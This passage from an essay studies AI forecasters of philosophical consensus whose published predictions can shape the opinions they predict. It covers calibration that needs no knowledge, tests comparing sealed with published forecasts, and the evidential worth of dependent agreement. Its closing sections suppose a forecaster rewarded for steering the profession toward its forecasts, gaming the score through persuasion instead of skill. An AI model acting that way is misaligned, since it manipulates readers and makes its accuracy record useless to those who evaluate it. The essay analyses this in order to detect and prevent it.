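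Kim and Perdomo separate the prediction from the objective. A model estimates the chance of each outcome for every forecast that might be issued, and whoever uses the model then chooses an objective. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast is the most accurate one, whether or not the pupil graduates. If the loss is 1 − y, where y is 1 when the pupil graduates, accuracy doesn't matter and the best forecast is whichever one makes graduation most likely. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single model, which they call a *performative omnipredictor*, can serve many objectives at once, including contradictory ones. It needn't be as complicated as the world it describes, only complicated enough for the objectives and the decision rules it competes with.

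For the 2046 question, the model would be an estimate of f for each thesis. In case B, announcing 100% would give T a 95% chance of winning, and announcing 0% would give it a 7.6% chance. Anyone with the model could therefore choose a forecast that steers the profession toward or away from T, so its builder would have to be as careful about who has access to it as about its accuracy.

Learning such a model requires data in which the forecasts were assigned at random. If the builder tests five forecasts, from 10% to 90%, and wants to estimate the real chance after each to within five points, she needs about 380 resolved theses per forecast, or 1,900 in all. She would have to publish forecasts on them that she had no reason to believe. The theory also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of its own case, which is reasonable for pupils but not for related theses, such as those on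 free will and moral responsibility.

The larger obstacle is defining "best". Schools, parents and pupils agree that graduating is better than dropping out, but philosophers disagree about whether the acceptance of a contested thesis would be progress or a mistake. The forecast was meant to find out which side is likely to be right. If the builder defines "best", the forecast promotes her own philosophy. If the profession votes on the definition, today's majority steers opinion in 2046, and the later survey can no longer correct that majority.

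Both camps might accept the objective of leaving T's chances where they would have been if nobody had read the forecast. In case A, that means announcing 30%, which is also accurate. In case B, it means announcing about 52%, because readers then bring the chance back to 50%. The builder would know that this forecast is two points too high. Someone who wants the 2046 survey to be evidence about T should still prefer it to a 10% forecast that is exactly accurate.

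## Telling a predicted consensus from a produced one

Whichever publishing rule a builder adopts, she will have to interpret the 2046 survey results. Suppose a widely read forecaster said in 2030 that there was an 85% chance most respondents would accept T, and most do. The forecaster gets the same score whether it worked out where the arguments were leading or its forecast led philosophers to accept T.

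In most fields, a long record of correct predictions would help to answer the question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and thinks their track records may be the best evidence available. His example is an eclipse forecast for Santa Fe in 2130, which only specialists can make now but anyone there that day will be able to check. Announcing an eclipse doesn't cause it, so a long run of correct forecasts has to come from knowledge. A forecaster of opinion could build the same record by influencing the opinions it forecasts, and ordinary people in 2046 won't be able to check whether T is true.

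### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proves that, with enough questions, a forecaster can always be calibrated, however its forecasts affect the outcomes. His standard is stricter than the usual one, because a tester multiplies each error by a weight that depends on the question and the forecast, then checks that the weighted errors average close to zero. One test might count only questions in ethics, and another might give more weight to high forecasts. If a forecaster passes all the tests, they can't distinguish the real results from results drawn at random using the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone looking at the data might therefore conclude that the forecaster predicted well and had no influence on the outcomes.

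The method requires no knowledge of the subject. One algorithm Perdomo uses keeps a list of its past forecasts and their errors, and chooses each new forecast where nearby past errors cancel out. If its forecasts around 40% have been too low and those around 60% too high, it forecasts something in between. This works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A program that had never read any philosophy could therefore build a calibrated record on philosophical opinion, although this might take a very large number of forecasts. For ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound on the average error falls to about one percentage point only after roughly a million forecasts.

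To show how little calibration proves, Perdomo imagines readers who follow almost any forecast. The real probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise.

| Announcement | Real chance of a yes | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 50.1% | 49.1% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and 50.1% on every question. The average forecast and the average result are then both 50.05%. Only a test that treated 50% and 50.1% as very different forecasts would detect the one-point errors, and Perdomo's result doesn't cover such tests. Detecting them would also take about 9,600 forecasts of exactly 50%.

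This forecaster is calibrated, but it gives every question nearly the same probability, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in the results. Its forecasts also determine each thesis's chance of winning. Each thesis had an even chance because the forecaster announced 50%, and would almost certainly have won if the forecaster had announced 100%.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to influence outcomes as well as match them. Influencing the outcome would be no improvement when the target is a consensus, because a forecaster that always announced 100% would achieve its loss of 0.01 through readers deferring to it.

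### Comparing sealed and published forecasts

To find out whether forecasts produce agreement, the builder has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Harel discusses an early version of this test from 1963, in which the philosopher R. C. Buck called a prediction "reflexive" only if people believed it and acted on it, and only if keeping it private would have changed whether it came true. A later version by Kopec counts any change in the event's probability, which suits forecasts stated as probabilities.

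Harel objects to definitions that leave out belief. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because the subject is topical, without considering whether the prediction is true, and their coverage makes it true. Harel doesn't count this as a reaction to the prediction, but the builder should, because a forecast about T could prompt many conferences and special issues even if nobody believed it. That attention alone could change the survey result.

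Since she can't both seal and publish a forecast for the same thesis, she has to choose at random which forecasts to publish and compare the two groups. Suppose the forecaster predicts acceptance for 200 theses and she publishes half of the forecasts. Philosophers come to accept 40 of the 100 theses with sealed forecasts and 70 of the 100 with published ones. The margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 13 points, so publication clearly had an effect. Anyone who saw only the published half would think the forecaster is much better than it is.

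The builder can also compare the forecasts she publishes with those she doesn't. If she picks at random which forecasts to publish and truthfully tells the model her choices before it makes them, an honest model in case A should give similar probabilities in both groups. Under the Brier loss, a steering model has a reason to make its published forecasts more extreme. The table shows what four forecasters would do, in percentages.

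| Forecaster | Sealed forecast | Published forecast | Real chance if sealed | Real chance if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, α = 0.3, honest | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Case A, α = 0.3, steering | 30 | 15 | 30 | 25.5 |
| Case B, self-consistent | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Case B, steering | 50 | 100 | 50 | 95 |

Checking calibration exposes the steering forecaster in case A but not the self-consistent forecaster in case B. The forecaster in case B would have a perfect record even though its forecasts cut the chance of acceptance from 50% to 10%. Comparing its sealed and published forecasts does reveal this effect, but a gap between them doesn't prove steering, since an honest model that predicts its forecast will change opinion would produce the same gap.

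Neither comparison shows readers' influence in the first row, where the forecast matches the baseline. If readers are contrarian, a steering forecaster publishes the less extreme forecast, so the builder should look for a systematic gap in either direction.

### Changes that follow a growing readership

A company that didn't keep any forecasts sealed can still check whether accuracy rises with readership while the model stays the same. Suppose that for ten years an unchanged model gives a 10% chance to theses that would have a 30% chance if no one read the forecasts. With no readers, the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If a growing readership raises the influence slope to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.20, and at a slope of 0.6 it falls to 0.15. Readership has made the forecasts more accurate, though they are as mistaken as before about what opinion would be without it.

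Accuracy can also improve because the questions became easier or because the model can look up more recent news. Sealed forecasts by the same model over the same years would help separate these explanations. If only the published forecasts improved, their influence on readers is the likely cause.

Opinion that narrows after a forecast's release is another warning sign. Studying chatbot users, Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign that a group is settling on one view. They arrange about 5.4 million concepts from users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Diversity is high when two concepts picked at random usually share only a very broad branch. They look for a sudden bend in the trend on the date a new model version is released, because most other influences change gradually.

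A builder could apply the same method to a forecast's release date, using theses with sealed forecasts for comparison. She would learn more from the reasons philosophers give than from their verdicts. Suppose defenders of T relied on eight different arguments before the release, and five years later 70% of them cite the argument in the forecaster's essay. They may have followed the forecaster, but we would see the same narrowing if the essay contained the best argument anyone had found. She can't tell from the narrowing which happened, but she does learn which argument to examine.

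### What agreement is worth as evidence

If the checks show that the forecast had some influence, a simple model estimates how much the agreement still counts in favour of T. Suppose independent inquiry reaches agreement on T with probability 0.6 if T is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that, with probability s, the profession doesn't inquire and just follows a forecast that T will be accepted. The chance of agreement is then s + 0.6(1 − s) if T is true and s + 0.2(1 − s) if it is false. The last column of the table is for someone who started out thinking T was equally likely to be true or false.

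| s | Chance of agreement if T is true | Chance of agreement if T is false | Belief in T after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

As s rises, agreement becomes more common and provides weaker evidence for T. If the profession fails to agree on T despite the forecast, belief in T falls from 50% to 33% for any s below 1. The size of this drop doesn't depend on s because a profession that went against the forecast must have inquired for itself.

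The builder can estimate s from her 200 theses. Without a published forecast, 40% ended in agreement, and with one, 70% did. That 30-point increase is half of the 60 points that remained, so s is about 0.5. With 100 theses in each group, the margin of error for s is about 0.17, so belief in T after agreement should be between 54% and 61%.

This calculation covers only the forecast's influence. If an everyday AI assistant also argues for the theses the forecaster favours, it influences both groups, and comparing them won't reveal that influence.

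### Followers, rumours and shared methods

In his paper, Goldman asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group of experts. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it.

Goldman supports this with probabilities. The value of an expert's belief as evidence depends on how much more likely she is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. When a second person agrees with her, we multiply by a second ratio, his probability of agreeing with her if the belief is true divided by his probability of agreeing with her if it is false. If he is equally likely to follow her either way, even if that likelihood is only 40%, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating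 reflector". In the model above, s is the chance that the whole profession acts as one.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent of one another unless we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by a third expert. An AI assistant that most philosophers consult would be a shared influence of this kind across the profession.

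Some philosophers question whether dependent opinions are worthless. *The problem of dependency* re-examines what it describes as the standard view, that such opinions are redundant and lead to overconfidence. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a similar challenge from Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people's agreement provides some evidence if they first check the answer or the reliability of its source, rather than copying blindly.

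Barnett defends the older view by defining dependence more carefully. One belief depends completely on another if, knowing the second, we could have been certain of the first in advance. Suppose Beth gets five out of six logic questions right, and Chad gives the same answer as she does to one of them. If he copied it blindly, his agreement adds nothing, and the answer is still 83% likely to be right. If he checks her work and corrects half her mistakes, we couldn't have been sure he would agree, and his agreement raises the probability to 91%. If he works alone and is as good as she is, it rises to 96%. A philosopher who reads a forecast and then examines the arguments is like Chad when he checks Beth's work.

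People's judgments can be completely dependent even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One woman uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. If the millions say the chicken is male and she says it is female, the evidence is evenly balanced, because the millions were certain to agree. Philosophers who privately ask the same assistant whether an argument for T works are in a similar position, although they may believe they have each checked it independently.

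### How much dependence a majority can survive

Philosophers have always influenced each other, so some dependence must be compatible with useful agreement. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, recounts an example from Thomas Kelly in which fifty people, each with a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, split 30 to 20. If they judged independently, the majority is more than 98% likely to be right. Jaksland shows that when individuals are fairly competent and dependence is moderate, a majority is still more reliable than its average member. He doesn't claim this settles the matter for philosophy, because nobody knows how competent or dependent philosophers are.

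Kelly's example shows how quickly a majority can lose its value as evidence when some of its members follow a forecast. If five of the 30 supporters accept the answer only because it was forecast to win, and the forecast itself carries no evidence, the useful split is 25 to 20 and the answer is about 88% likely to be right. If ten of them are followers, the useful split is 20 to 20 and the majority provides no evidence for the answer.

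Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, is not very worried about philosophers' answers depending on one another. She cites Jeremy Waldron's view that what matters is whether someone chooses an answer just because someone else did, and she thinks philosophers don't typically do this. But she was discussing the influence of other philosophers, and non-specialists may defer more readily to a trusted AI forecast than to a colleague.

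Smith's own objection is that we have little reason to think philosophers as a group do better than chance on many questions. People tend to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found a study more convincing when it favoured their side, and Smith cites evidence that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. If she is right about T, independent inquiry might be as likely to reach agreement on it when it is false as when it is true. Even a consensus that nobody steered would then be worthless as evidence, so the consensus target would fail even if forecasts had no influence. But a biased group can still do better than chance, and her argument is compatible with philosophers doing so on some questions.

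### When the forecast itself is evidence

A defender of the forecaster could reply that following its forecasts may be reasonable. If it is good at predicting what independent inquiry would conclude, its forecast is evidence about T as soon as it appears. Suppose it predicts that conclusion correctly 90% of the time, whether or not T is true. The chance that it forecasts acceptance is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 if T is true, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 if T is false. A forecast of acceptance alone therefore raises belief in T from 50% to 69%.

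The reply is correct, but it means that the later agreement adds little evidence for T. If philosophers simply follow the forecast, confidence in T stays at 69% however many of them agree. If s is 0.8, their agreement raises it to 70%, and if s is 0.5, to 72%. It reaches 75% only if everyone inquired independently. A reader who counts the forecast as evidence in 2030, and then counts philosophers' deference to it as further evidence in 2046, has counted the same evidence twice.

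The reply also assumes that the 90% is real, which only sealed forecasts can show. It requires the published forecast to be the model's honest estimate of what independent inquiry would conclude. If the model chose a forecast because it was the easiest to make true, that forecast would be no evidence for T, even if the model's sealed forecasts were very accurate.

### Moved by arguments or by the number

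A defender of the forecaster could also point out that an AI system may find good arguments. Goldman says a second expert's agreement counts if she listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and found that the reasons held up against them. She would probably have rejected a bad argument, so her accepting this one is evidence. Philosophers who come to accept T by working through an AI system's essay could be in the same position, even though they would never have accepted T without it.

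Philosophers' agreement with an argument is evidence for its thesis only if they are more likely to accept the argument when the thesis is true. Suppose they accept the system's essays 70% of the time when the thesis is true and 50% of the time when it is false. Their agreement should then raise a reader's confidence in the thesis from 50% to 58%. If the essays are so persuasive that philosophers accept 70% of them either way, their agreement should leave the reader's confidence at 50%. The experiments on AI persuasion make this a realistic worry.

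A builder could test how well philosophers tell good arguments from bad ones by giving them essays on once-disputed questions in logic or probability that are now settled. The same system would write all the essays, half of them arguing for the right answer and half for the wrong one. Philosophers who accept both kinds equally often are being persuaded by the system's prose. The test is only indirect evidence about T, since mistakes in ethics may be harder to spot than mistakes in probability.

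Revisions to a forecast can help detect people who follow it. If the forecaster lowers T's chance from 80% to 60% without publishing a new argument, philosophers whose opinions rest on the arguments have little reason to change their minds. If support for T then falls across the profession within a year, many philosophers were relying on the forecast, unless some news affected both them and the forecaster. To rule that out, the builder would need to compare people who saw the revision with people who didn't.

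### What the reward teaches

When a developer rewards a model for predicting a consensus that the model helped to produce, the reward no longer measures philosophical skill. A forecaster that knows nothing about philosophy could toss a coin to predict whether philosophers will accept or reject a thesis T. If the profession follows its forecast 80% of the time, and otherwise reaches its own conclusion, which matches the coin toss half the time, the forecaster is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. A skilled forecaster that nobody reads might also be right 90% of the time, by correctly predicting the result of independent inquiry. A developer who looks only at results would reward the two equally, although only the skilled one's forecast is evidence about T.

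Influence also reduces the reward for becoming more skilled. If nobody reads the forecasts, going from coin tosses to skilled forecasting raises the success rate from 50% to 90%. If the profession follows the forecast 80% of the time, the same improvement raises it only from 90% to 98%. The coin-tossing forecaster could also reach 98% without becoming more skilled, by getting the profession to follow it 96% of the time. If training rewards each published forecast by its own result, it rewards both skill and persuasiveness, and becoming more persuasive may well be easier.

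A training method that doesn't reward steering can still pass on an earlier forecaster's bias. Suppose the first forecaster slightly favors theses that sound scientific, and its forecasts lead readers to accept many of them. A successor trained on the survey results will learn that philosophers tend to accept scientific-sounding theses, and it will score well because they now do. But if its developers then use it to judge philosophical arguments, it will favor those theses as though a generation of inquiry had supported them, when the preference came from its predecessor.

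The builder can avoid some of this by training only on results for theses whose forecasts she kept sealed, as long as the assistants philosophers used weren't promoting the same preference.
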